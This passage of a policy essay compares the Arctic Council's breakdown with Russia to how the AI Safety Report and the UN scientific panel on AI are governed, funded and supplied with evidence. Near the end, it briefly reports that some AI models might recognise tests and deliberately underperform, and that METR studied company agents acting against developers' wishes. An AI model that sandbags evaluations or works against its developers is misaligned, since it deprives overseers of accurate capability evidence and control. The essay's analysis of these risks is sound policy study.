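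Not much has changed since. *Kenneth Høegh's mission to keep the Arctic talking* (Thorsson, June 2026) describes how Høegh, who chairs the Arctic Council's senior officials, travels constantly to meet the members separately because they can no longer all sit together. He had just finished a trial of three small-group consultations that brought state officials, Indigenous organizations and working groups into the same discussions. *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, similarly reports that senior officials hold no meetings and that experts work only remotely. On 5 December 2026 Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told Sputnik that she saw almost no chance of restarting substantive dialogue soon (*专家：北极理事会框架内目前不大可能开展全面对话*, 2026).

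### Unpaid dues and the dispute over Greenland

Russia has stopped paying its share of the Arctic Council secretariat's costs. Balton and Haig date this to 2022, while Thorsson and ICWA put it in 2024. The share was modest, so the decision matters more as a warning than as a loss of income. Russia gave another warning in 2025 by blocking a Dutch proposal, which other members supported, to host a workshop on search and rescue. It had already left a similar forum for the Barents region in September 2023.

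Russia also has a grievance about money. It was the main contributor to the Council's project fund, which mostly paid for environmental clean-ups in the Russian Arctic, and some of its contributions are still frozen in the fund. Balton and Haig suggest that if relations improve, this money might go to small projects that benefit several members, including Russia.

The dispute over Greenland is between two of the seven states that paused Arctic Council work with Russia in 2022, the United States and Denmark. Since returning to office in 2025, President Trump has repeatedly said he intends to take control of the island, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. The United States, Denmark and Greenland reached a security agreement in September 2026, but *World Insights* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported a month later that trust had not recovered.

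Diplomats have kept this quarrel out of the Council. When Thorsson asked Høegh, a Greenlander, about American designs on the island, Høegh answered, "I don't deal with bilateral issues between the Arctic states." A colleague added that the three governments were handling Greenland's status in a separate, discreet process. The Council suspended work with Russia for invading Ukraine, which is not a member, but has kept working with the United States, whose president wants another member's territory. Moscow could call this a double standard, though the American threats, however alarming, are not an invasion. The American objection to the words "climate change" may endanger the science more directly, because climate change is a large part of what AMAP assesses.

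### What the missing stations would have shown

The best measurement of the scientific loss comes from *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen et al., 2024), which examined INTERACT, the largest network of land-based research stations in the far north. The paper assessed whether the station sites are typical of the Arctic as a whole, and how much less typical they become without the Russian ones. The analysis covered 60 stations north of 59°N, 17 of them in Russia.

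They estimated conditions in each place using eight climate models of the kind that the IPCC relies on, averaged over 2016–2020. For each of eight variables, they compared the distribution of values at the stations with the distribution across the whole region, excluding the Greenland ice sheet. Their measure, the D value, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 30% of Arctic land is colder than −15°C but only 10% of the stations are in places that cold, the gap at that temperature is 0.2. A perfectly representative network would score 0.

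For scale, they calculated the same measure for the difference between today's Arctic and the Arctic of 2096–2100 under a very-high-emissions scenario. The averages were as follows.

| Variable | All 60 stations | Without the 17 Russian stations | Projected change by 2096–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Precipitation | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Snow depth | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
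| Soil moisture | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Vegetation biomass | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soil carbon | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Net plant growth | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Carbon released by soil organisms | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Even with its Russian stations, the network over-represented warmer, wetter and snowier places with less vegetation and soil carbon. Without them, the mismatch between the stations and the whole region grew for every variable, by about a third for air temperature and by 86% for the carbon that soil organisms release. For vegetation, it grew because about half of the network's stations in the northern forest zone are Russian, including all of those in the Siberian taiga. Excluding the Russian stations lowers the median plant biomass at the stations from about 0.35 to 0.16 kilograms of carbon per square metre, while the median for the whole region is 0.56.

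Some of the increase in D would have happened wherever the lost stations were, because a smaller sample usually matches the whole less well. A rough calculation suggests that losing 17 stations at random would raise D by about 0.02. The actual increases range from 0.06 to 0.11, so most of the effect comes from losing the Russian stations in particular.

The study's most quoted finding is that some biases are as large as the changes expected by the end of the century. This is true of the total bias without Russia in precipitation and vegetation. The paper also says that the *increase* in bias was this large, but its average figures do not support that. Leaving out Russia adds about 0.08 for precipitation and 0.09 for vegetation, against projected changes of 0.31 and 0.21. Rolf Rødven, AMAP's executive secretary, went further in High North News' *Believes the Arctic Council Will Survive*, saying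 that without Russian data on vegetation, climate models "are set back 80 years in time". The study used models to describe the Arctic and assessed how well the stations sample it. It did not test how well models perform with or without Russian data.

López-Blanco and colleagues note other limits. They call their measure one of *potential* representativeness because the stations do not all record the same things in the same way. Conditions around each station also vary at a scale too fine for the models to capture. The comparison treats the Russian stations as if they no longer existed, though a station can keep measuring without sharing its results.

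Recent data on pollutants in Russian Arctic wildlife and people were already sparse before the break. A 2022 review, *Forty-Year Biomonitoring of Environmental Contaminants in Russian Arctic*, found that most studies dated from the 1990s. A large project with AMAP and the Russian Indigenous association covered four regions in 2001–2004, and only single projects in a few places followed. The break therefore cut off less existing data on these pollutants than Russia's size would suggest, but it made new surveys on the scale of the 2001–2004 project much harder to arrange.

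Western researchers also have habits to correct. *Increases in Arctic Extreme Climatic Events Are Linked to Negative Fitness Effects*, a 2025 review of how extreme winter weather affects Arctic plants and animals, found that about 65% of the studies it used came from around Abisko, in northern Sweden. It says the bias has grown since the invasion, but cites López-Blanco and colleagues for this and adds no new measurement. Rees and Büntgen point to a separate estimate by Schuur and colleagues for the sites that measure carbon moving between Arctic land and air, which also suggests a substantial loss. More stations in the Canadian high Arctic, another thinly covered region, would help with the general problem of uneven coverage but would not show what is happening in the taiga.

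INTERACT is a separate network from the Council, with European Union funding, and its leaders describe the Russian stations as "on pause" in UArctic's *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*. The Council's pause alone therefore does not explain this bias, and restoring the Council's meetings would not by itself bring the stations back.

### Losing colleagues and losing ministers

Satellite images can partly replace missing measurements, but scientists also need to know how the measurements they do have were made. According to ICWA's account, a team using someone else's data has to learn which instruments were used, how they were calibrated, and even how values were entered in a spreadsheet. Much of this comes out in conversation, so a Siberian temperature record that arrives with no one to answer questions about it is less useful than the same record was in 2021.

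Rees and Büntgen describe how those conversations stopped. Western institutions are generally not allowed to work with Russian ones, and although most tolerate contact between individuals, the conditions for it are poor. Sanctions limit Russian researchers' access to equipment. Over a million people are estimated to have left Russia since the invasion, most of them highly educated. Some of the scientists who stayed are probably afraid to be seen working with colleagues in "unfriendly" countries, and Western scientists may keep their distance to protect them. Russia's Arctic research was already becoming less international before the invasion. Its output grew between 2010 and 2020, but a shrinking share of it involved international collaboration.

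Online meetings have restored some of this contact. In spring 2025 AMAP published reports on climate change, microplastics and radioactivity. Radioactivity is a sensitive subject, but Rødven said that researchers from Norway, Russia and the United States had reached consensus on that report online. Russia still takes part in communication exercises for search and rescue and oil spills once or twice a year.

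But online meetings don't work as well as a week together in person. The Arctic spans so many time zones that somebody is always up at night, and connections in remote communities often fail. Balton and Haig add that people no longer get to know each other over coffee, which is how many projects began. Rødven describes the cooperation as functional, while Balton and Haig describe progress as inconsistent and often slow. Both may be true, since a group can finish a report it had nearly completed and still struggle to start the next one.

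The Council has also lost much of its political authority. Senior officials no longer meet the working groups to hear about their projects and give direction, so the chair and the working groups have to manage by themselves. AMAP's 2025 climate update came with a summary for policymakers, but ministers did not meet to receive it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant marked the Council's thirtieth anniversary with *Семь бед, один совет* (2026), which recalled that people once considered the Council the "shadow government of the Arctic" and observed that the world increasingly doubts its exclusive role.

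Governments could restore this authority quite quickly if they wanted to, because it depends on ministers agreeing to meet. Working relationships would take years to rebuild. Rees and Büntgen write that international collaboration is "not a tap" that one can quickly turn on again. Any measurements missed during the break, such as the soil temperature at a Siberian site in 2023, can never be made.

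### Was the pause justified?

Hardly anyone in the West argues that the seven should have attended Russian-led meetings as usual in the spring of 2022. Russia would have presided over a forum for peaceful cooperation while its army was attacking Ukraine, and the other members' presence would have suggested that the invasion was tolerable. Even critics of Russia's scientific isolation accept this. Rees and Büntgen write that Western governments "rightly" isolate Russia, but ask them to protect contact between individual scientists.

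The dispute is mainly about what should have followed. Western governments have argued that any further easing would be a concession to Russia and undermine the effort to isolate it. Torsten Kjølby Nielsen, the Danish kingdom's senior Arctic official, told Thorsson that nobody could expect the Council to function normally without a satisfactory solution to the war.

Balton and Haig reply that Western governments do not apply this standard anywhere else. Russian experts and officials regularly get visas for meetings of other international bodies, and the parties to the central Arctic fisheries treaty, including Russia, have met in person every year since it took effect in 2021. If Norwegian and Russian officials can meet in person to discuss fisheries, it is hard to see why permafrost specialists may only meet online. One possible answer is that the Council symbolizes friendship in a way that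 a fisheries treaty does not, so a photograph of its members together would carry a different message. That is a much stronger reason to keep ministers apart than to stop a dozen specialists from meeting without photographers.

All six Indigenous organizations said that the seven governments had not consulted them about the pause, despite the promise in the Council's founding declaration, according to ICWA. Many of their concerns cross borders, and they had relied on the Council to work on them together. One Sámi politician told ICWA, "We have a seat at the table. That doesn't mean we have a voice." The organizations have influence over individual projects, but they had no say in whether those projects continued. All six, including the Russian association, met in person in October 2023, Gunn-Britt Retter of the Saami Council told High North News. The working groups were still limited to written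 exchanges at the time.

In RIA Novosti's *В МИД прокомментировали затянувшуюся паузу в работе Арктического совета* (2026), a Russian foreign ministry official said that the pause in the Arctic Council's work had dragged on and had not been Russia's choice. The other seven members did stop the meetings, but they did so because Russia chose to invade Ukraine. Russia's refusal to pay its dues has since added to the Council's difficulties.

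The initial pause seems defensible, but the continuing ban on in-person working group meetings seems much less so. After four years, the ban still clearly harms the science, and the same governments' conduct elsewhere suggests that they do not believe such meetings reward Russia. The failure to consult Indigenous organizations is even harder to excuse, because a few telephone calls would not have weakened the response to the invasion.

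### How far the case carries over to AI

The Arctic Council grew out of the thaw at the end of the Cold War. By 2022 its experts had worked together for decades, which did not prevent the break but probably made the repair easier. Norway had long practice in dealing with Russia, and the radioactivity report continued an established programme. The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel began when the United States and China were already rivals, and they have had little time to build similar working relationships. Being founded amid rivalry may prepare them better for quarrels over tariffs or chip exports, because nobody expected friendship. But in a military crisis, for example over Taiwan, governments would face the same pressure to cut contact as they did in 2022, and they would have fewer old colleagues to call.

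A larger difference is that the rivalry between Russia and the West was never about Arctic science. Norway gains no obvious advantage over Russia by learning how fast Siberian soil is thawing, but a test showing what a country's best AI model can do in a cyberattack could be very useful to its rival. Governments therefore have reason to withhold evidence about AI even when relations are good, so an AI assessment may have gaps in its evidence from the start, which the Arctic Council faced only after Russia invaded Ukraine. The closest Arctic parallel is radioactivity. The 2025 report is an encouraging sign that experts can agree on a sensitive subject when relations are bad, but it is only one report, on a topic where AMAP had long experience.

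The sources of data also differ, which might make AI assessments less vulnerable to a political break. Arctic measurements come mostly from public bodies, so a break between governments quickly cut off the supply. Much of the evidence about AI comes from companies and published research. If Washington and Beijing stopped speaking, an assessor in Nairobi could still read Chinese papers and test any Chinese model whose developer had released it for download. But this evidence depends on what companies choose to publish, and a government could probably stop them.

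AI also changes much faster than permafrost. Two missing years leave a permanent gap in a temperature record, but the data on either side are still useful, and an assessment that appears every few years can absorb some delay. With AI, less of the evidence is lost for good, because testers can go back to an old model if its developer has kept it, but by then governments may have made their decisions without that evidence. The UN Panel would miss two of its annual reports if it stopped for as long as the time between the Arctic pause and the first online meetings.

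## Who commissions, appoints and pays for AI assessments

Britain started the AI Safety Report largely on its own initiative, which made the process quick. The Bletchley summit took place in November 2023, and by February 2024 the report had rules that scheduled its first publication for that spring. The UN Panel, which belongs to 193 member states, took longer. The states promised it in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Both bodies review existing research and make no policy recommendations. In the table, the column on the AI Safety Report is based on the rules for its first edition.

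| | AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Founding act** | The Bletchley summit, then rules published in February 2024 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| **Sponsor** | The British government, with the other states at the summit | The UN's member states, through the General Assembly |
| **Chair** | Yoshua Bengio | Bengio and Maria Ressa, elected by the members |
| **Who picks the authors** | The chair, with advice from the secretariat | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the Assembly appoints them |
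| **Role of governments** | They nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts | They can nominate candidates, vote on the list and question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| **Secretariat** | British | Coordinated by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| **Funding** | The rules name no funder besides the British host | Existing UN resources, plus gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

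### A chair with the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the rules for the first edition, gives the chair almost complete control. The chair decides the scope, appoints the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on content and wording. Governments take part through an advisory panel of 31 members nominated by the nations at Bletchley, plus one nominated by the UN. The panel meets at least twice for each report. Governments can object to a paragraph through their nominees, but they cannot stop publication.

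This design is fast and hard to block, but it depends heavily on trust in the chair and the host country. The rules do not say who chooses the chair or who could replace him. The secretariat helps to recruit the writers, collects the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. A Chinese official would see a British secretariat handling China's comments on a document under British Crown copyright. A rival state has only the chair's reputation as assurance that its comments were handled properly, though this does not mean anyone mishandled them.

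The summit's guest list also determined who could comment. The United States and China attended, while Russia and most developing countries did not. Under the rules, the advisory panel's membership is to be reconsidered after each later summit, and reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. But the rules provide no disclosure form, no committee to review disclosures and no procedure for a writer to step aside.

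### Choosing forty people

The UN's procedure is more elaborate because more governments had to accept the result. In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and genders, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and no UN employee could serve. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members had to keep their disclosures up to date.

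According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the call ran for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The resolution sets no rule for weighing a stronger researcher against a better regional balance, which left these bodies a good deal of discretion.

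The United Nations panel has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and Russia has one. But the cap on nationality limits national influence less than it seems to. According to the posts listed on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, eight members hold positions at American universities, and only two of them count as Americans. The others are nationals of Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. No member from outside China lists a post in China.

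Beijing could reasonably complain about this, and Washington could fairly answer that an Iranian professor in Pittsburgh hardly speaks for the American government. A second cap, on how many members work in any one country, would address the complaint but would hurt some of the countries the Panel most wants to include, because the members from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Nigeria and Senegal all hold posts at universities in Europe or North America.

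### The vote of 117 to 2

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The American delegation demanded a recorded vote that morning on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote on the list of 40 panel members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The other 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position.

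The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", saying she did so "with sovereignty in mind". She called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune also quotes her as saying, "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

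Taken literally, this is wrong, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". But the same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others where the Panel presents its report. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The Panel's evidence will therefore inform a negotiation, and a government that opposes the negotiation has some reason to be wary of the evidence. A scientific panel with no policy forum attached would have been harder to attack in this way, but developing countries, which wanted a say in how the world governs AI, might have seen less point in it.

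It is less clear why the United States accepted the terms in August but opposed the appointments in February. The words "as currently constituted" could refer to the members or to the design, and the UN's account mentions no complaint about any particular person. The United States also declined to back the 2026 AI Safety Report, so it may not have been objecting only to the UN.

### What "personal capacity" can guarantee

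Despite the American vote, two Americans sit on the Panel: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder. The Chinese members are Haitao Song, whose UN biography mentions work on "high-level policy-making", and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

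All members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity. According to the panel's first report, published in July 2026, they are "experts on mission", a UN status with its own regulations on conduct and accountability. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source.

Kumar and Palmer kept their seats on the Panel even though the United States voted against it, because they had never held them on the US government's behalf. By contrast, government delegations run the Arctic Council's working groups, so the groups stopped meeting when the governments did. The promise to act independently also gives Panel members a ready answer when officials try to influence them.

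A member's promise not to take government instructions is much less effective against unspoken influence than against direct orders. A scientist whose laboratory depends on a ministry can usually guess which findings the ministry would dislike. Even a real breach would be hard to prove, because a member who repeats the government's view may sincerely hold it. The promise also does not bind the government, which can still cut a grant or block a promotion.

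The July report offers some evidence of members' independence from their governments. It warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that any member could have put a disagreement on record at the end, but nobody did (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). It is mildly encouraging that members from China, Russia and the United States all let the warning through. But it accuses no country, and the report says that members need not endorse every point. A finding that embarrassed a member's own government would be a better test of independence. The Panel may make few such findings, since its remit excludes military AI.

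Ukraine doubted that it was enough for members to serve in a personal capacity. Its representative supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Neznamov, citing close links to Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank". That exaggerates his job at Sberbank, which covers what the bank calls human-centric AI. But Ukraine had found a real gap, because the resolution requires candidates to disclose their interests without saying which interests should rule someone out.

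### How much say should governments have?

According to Oweke, negotiators easily agreed that the Panel should be independent of technology companies, but not that it should be independent of governments. Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts, and they wanted governments to keep a "tenuous link" to the Panel for giving administrative and governance guidance. Northern states strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

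Developing countries have a legitimate reason to want a channel for governments into the Panel's work. A country with few AI researchers and no large AI company has hardly any other way to influence it. Uganda's representative told the June briefing that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. American ideas already reach the Panel through the universities where members teach and the papers they cite. Uganda therefore loses more than the United States does without a channel for governments. But a channel open to Uganda would also be open to the United States, China and Russia, which have far more diplomats to use it.

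The negotiators never settled this. Oweke says they accepted a vague resolution out of political expediency. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, whereas the UN Panel's co-chairs, with up to three vice-chairs, have to work out such rules themselves. This arrangement is close to what the North wanted. In August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should mistake this for giving up their core priorities.

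Governments can still influence the Panel in two less formal ways. They can tell it what they want, as they did at the June briefing. China asked for practical recommendations and attention to building up poorer countries' capabilities, Russia asked for political neutrality and a strictly non-military report, and India warned against dwelling only on risks. Before China and Russia spoke, Bengio had told the meeting that the Panel would make no recommendations, because recommendations would quickly politicize it. Governments can also change or end the Panel. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms during a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The Panel's next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May of that year, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The members will therefore be writing it with their renewal in mind,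 and will have a reason to avoid annoying the majority.

#### The Oxford proposal

While the resolution was still under negotiation, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a more orderly arrangement in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). States and experts would have separate bodies. The AI Expert Committee would have two advisory councils, one for civil society and one for industry, with seats for large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI. Each of the committee's working groups could include up to three experts with ties to industry.

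The advantage is that everyone could see who was speaking for whom. Developing countries would have had their link to the Panel, and a company's engineers could explain how they train a model without also voting on whether it is dangerous. But applying the limit of three per group to the UN Panel's seven working groups would allow up to 21 people with industry ties, although they would be contributors to a group and not necessarily full members of the committee.

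The body for states is the risky part. If it worked by consensus, as the Arctic Council does, one large state could block the budget or the next round of appointments. The United States would have had the motive and the means to do so in February 2026. The actual Panel survived American opposition because the Assembly could appoint its members by majority vote and no committee of governments supervises its work. A state body would be worth having only if it voted by majority and had a few limited powers, such as suggesting questions and approving the rules on conflicts of interest. A body with power over the text would probably have confirmed the Northern states' fears.

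### Donors and unpaid work

The resolution tasked the Panel with writing an annual report and asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources". It also encouraged voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector, provided that the UN made them public. The resolution does not bar an AI company from paying for the assessment of its own products, as long as the contribution is disclosed.

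The donors listed in the July report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with technology wealth. None is an AI company. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them. Money is still short. Bengio told the Assembly that a three-day meeting in Madrid in April had been crucial to the report, and asked governments to keep paying for such meetings.

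The donor list also includes none of the rival states, and the three governments on it are American allies. The Health Effects Institute avoided this imbalance by taking equal shares from its two opposed sponsors. The Panel cannot do the same while Washington rejects it, and a large Chinese gift without a matching American one would create a new imbalance. A common fund with many small contributors and a cap on each one's share would be more realistic.

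The largest contribution to the Panel may be its members' time, which does not appear on the donor list. A UN official told reporters that members would receive no pay, according to Citizen Portal. The Panel held more than 60 online meetings in about three months, and most members attended two or three a week. Their employers paid for much of this time. Google can spare a senior researcher more easily than a small university in Cabo Verde can, so unpaid service favors the institutions whose influence governments wanted to limit.

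### A secretariat with its own interests

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat and raises its funds, although, according to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give it the job. UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some lobby governments for positions that would strengthen their own role. The states wanted to spread the work across the UN agencies that deal with AI, and the resolution mentions a working group of those agencies but not the digital office.

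The office works on digital policy, so it would benefit from a finding that the world needs more international coordination on AI, whether or not the finding was true. The UN has some protection against this conflict of interest. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing, and they answer to the Panel on questions of content. The UN also states that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the findings need no UN approval.

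The July report also lists nine rapporteurs, all UN officials, from bodies including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. The resolution bars UN employees from being members, so it would be useful to know how much of the text these officials wrote. Britain asked in June how the Panel had divided the drafting between members and others. Ressa mentioned "clear and limited roles" for those who support the Panel, but a short public description of those roles would answer the question better.

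### Employers, investors and the Umeå critique

The four members whom Oweke counts as working for large American technology companies are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. They sit on the Panel as nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so a list of members by country, like the one at the front of the July report, does not show that American companies employ a tenth of the Panel. The cap on affiliation limits each company to two members but does not limit the total number of members who work for companies, so twenty companies could have two each.

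A week after the July report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that it had not shown the Panel to be independent. They work at Umeå University in Sweden. They do not claim that anyone has captured the Panel. Their complaint is that the report names its donors without giving amounts or conditions, includes no declarations of members' interests, and does not explain how the Panel chose its priorities. They note that its emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk resembles the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They want five changes:

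- a published method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding what counts as consensus
- a public record of the deliberations, with meeting summaries and replies to outside comments
- open presentation of disagreements, with a stated level of confidence for each position
- full declarations of interests and donations, and a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside
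- pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat.

Tucker and colleagues overstate their critique when they write that neither the report nor the Panel's organizing documents address independence from industry or from states. The resolution requires disclosure, the report describes the members' promise to refuse instructions, and the drafting staff must answer to the Panel, which already provides part of a firewall. Publishing the deliberations could also backfire. A Chinese or Russian member might say less in a meeting if officials at home could read the minutes, so any summaries should probably leave out names.

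The demand to publish declarations is much harder to rebut, because members already have to make them and publishing them would take little extra work. At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the Panel handles conflicts of interest in practice. Ressa replied that members update their disclosures, that confidentiality rules apply, and that the Panel strictly limits who can see its meetings and documents. These measures may well keep company lobbyists out, but they don't help outsiders judge the Panel's own members.

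Tucker and colleagues' article ends with two disclosures. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that first recommended creating the Panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Disclosing these facts lets readers take them into account when judging the argument, though neither fact refutes it.

In September 2026 the British outlet Byline Times reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after an investigation by the outlet. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleged that the Panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. The seriousness of such a tie depends on its form. A member who owned shares in Anthropic would gain if the company's reputation improved. A member whose institute once received a grant from a foundation that also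 backed OpenAI would have a much weaker interest, and one that may be common among AI researchers. The resolution expected some members to have conflicts, and acknowledging one does not show that anyone changed a finding. Still, if the Panel had published its members' declarations in July, readers could have judged such ties before a newspaper presented them as an exposure.

### How other bodies handle disclosure

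Tucker and colleagues compare how three international bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. IPCC authors disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews them.

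The IPCC's method protects privacy and leaves the judgement to people who know the rules. But an official in Beijing or Washington has to trust the committee, and may trust it no more than the Panel itself. A public database lets officials check the disclosures themselves. It also gives hostile governments and journalists material to use against members, which might deter some good scientists. Tucker and colleagues prefer the public, itemized approach, which is probably right for the UN Panel. Its members' employers are already public and a cause of suspicion, so keeping their other interests secret would do little to protect them. Reporting shareholdings in broad bands would spare members some embarrassment.

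The Panel also needs a committee like the IPCC's, with the power to reassign work, because publishing a conflict of interest would not settle how to handle it. For example, Nickel could explain how companies train large models, while someone else drafted any assessment of Meta's models.

The same approach would help with a conflict of interest that involves no money. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, and Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the AI Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Scientists routinely cite their own work, but a government that finds the two reports in agreement might treat them as independent, even though the second drew on the first and Bengio helped lead both. The Panel could ask members who had no part in the AI Safety Report to check the claims it takes from that report, and say in its own report that they did.

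## What evidence an AI assessment can see

The AI Safety Report and the UN Panel review existing research, so they can describe an AI model's capability only if someone with access to the model has measured it and released the result. AMAP similarly depends on national monitoring programmes, but those programmes don't need a company's permission to measure permafrost. A few firms in two rival states hold much of the information an AI assessor would most like to have.

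The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave figures for this concentration in its July 2026 report. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of all these models.

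The computing shares cover only clusters that outside researchers know about. A Chinese company that has obtained restricted American chips has good reason not to disclose them, so China's share may be too low. The shares are also based on where machines are located, and their users may be in another country. But even if China's true share were twice as large, a university in Nairobi still could not train a frontier model to check another developer's claims.

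### Relying on developers' own tests

The UN Panel admits that government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel's own claims about capabilities also rest heavily on work by developers and groups close to them, and that the report does not explain how it corrects for this. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

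This criticism is partly right. The UN Panel took its chart of benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research group, and cites measurements of task length by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Neither develops frontier models, but both can test only what developers let them use, and they may not know whether a model saw the test questions during training. The Panel lists this problem itself and adds that some models can recognize a test and might deliberately score badly on it.

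The Panel could address much of the criticism by labelling its evidence, similar to the way AMAP grades laboratory data by its documentation. The labels could distinguish three kinds of results: those that outsiders have repeated on a downloadable model, those that outsiders obtained through special access, and those that only the developer has seen. Labels would be useful whatever the Panel does about members' conflicts of interest, because a claim based on Google's tests depends on those tests no matter who writes it.

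### What companies keep secret

Outsiders sometimes get much closer access, but they cannot always publish what they see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

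METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Its report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. This is far better than redacting evidence without saying so. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure about it. Other scientists might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't examine it to find out.

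The access did let METR disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the Risk Report, METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Companies hide some kinds of information more than others. Early in 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. The reason is probably commercial. A competitor gains little from learning that Google's agents sometimes misbehave, but a lot from learning how Anthropic speeds up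 its research. Two assessments are a small sample, but if this holds more widely, assessors should expect better evidence about failures than about the pace of progress.

The "other AI developers" include Chinese ones, so the redactions also keep the evidence from some of the people an international assessment most needs to persuade. An official in Beijing would have to take an American nonprofit's word about an American company. The AI Safety Report or the UN Panel could still cite METR's estimate as an informed judgement, as long as it says that readers cannot check the evidence behind the estimate.

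### What governments keep secret

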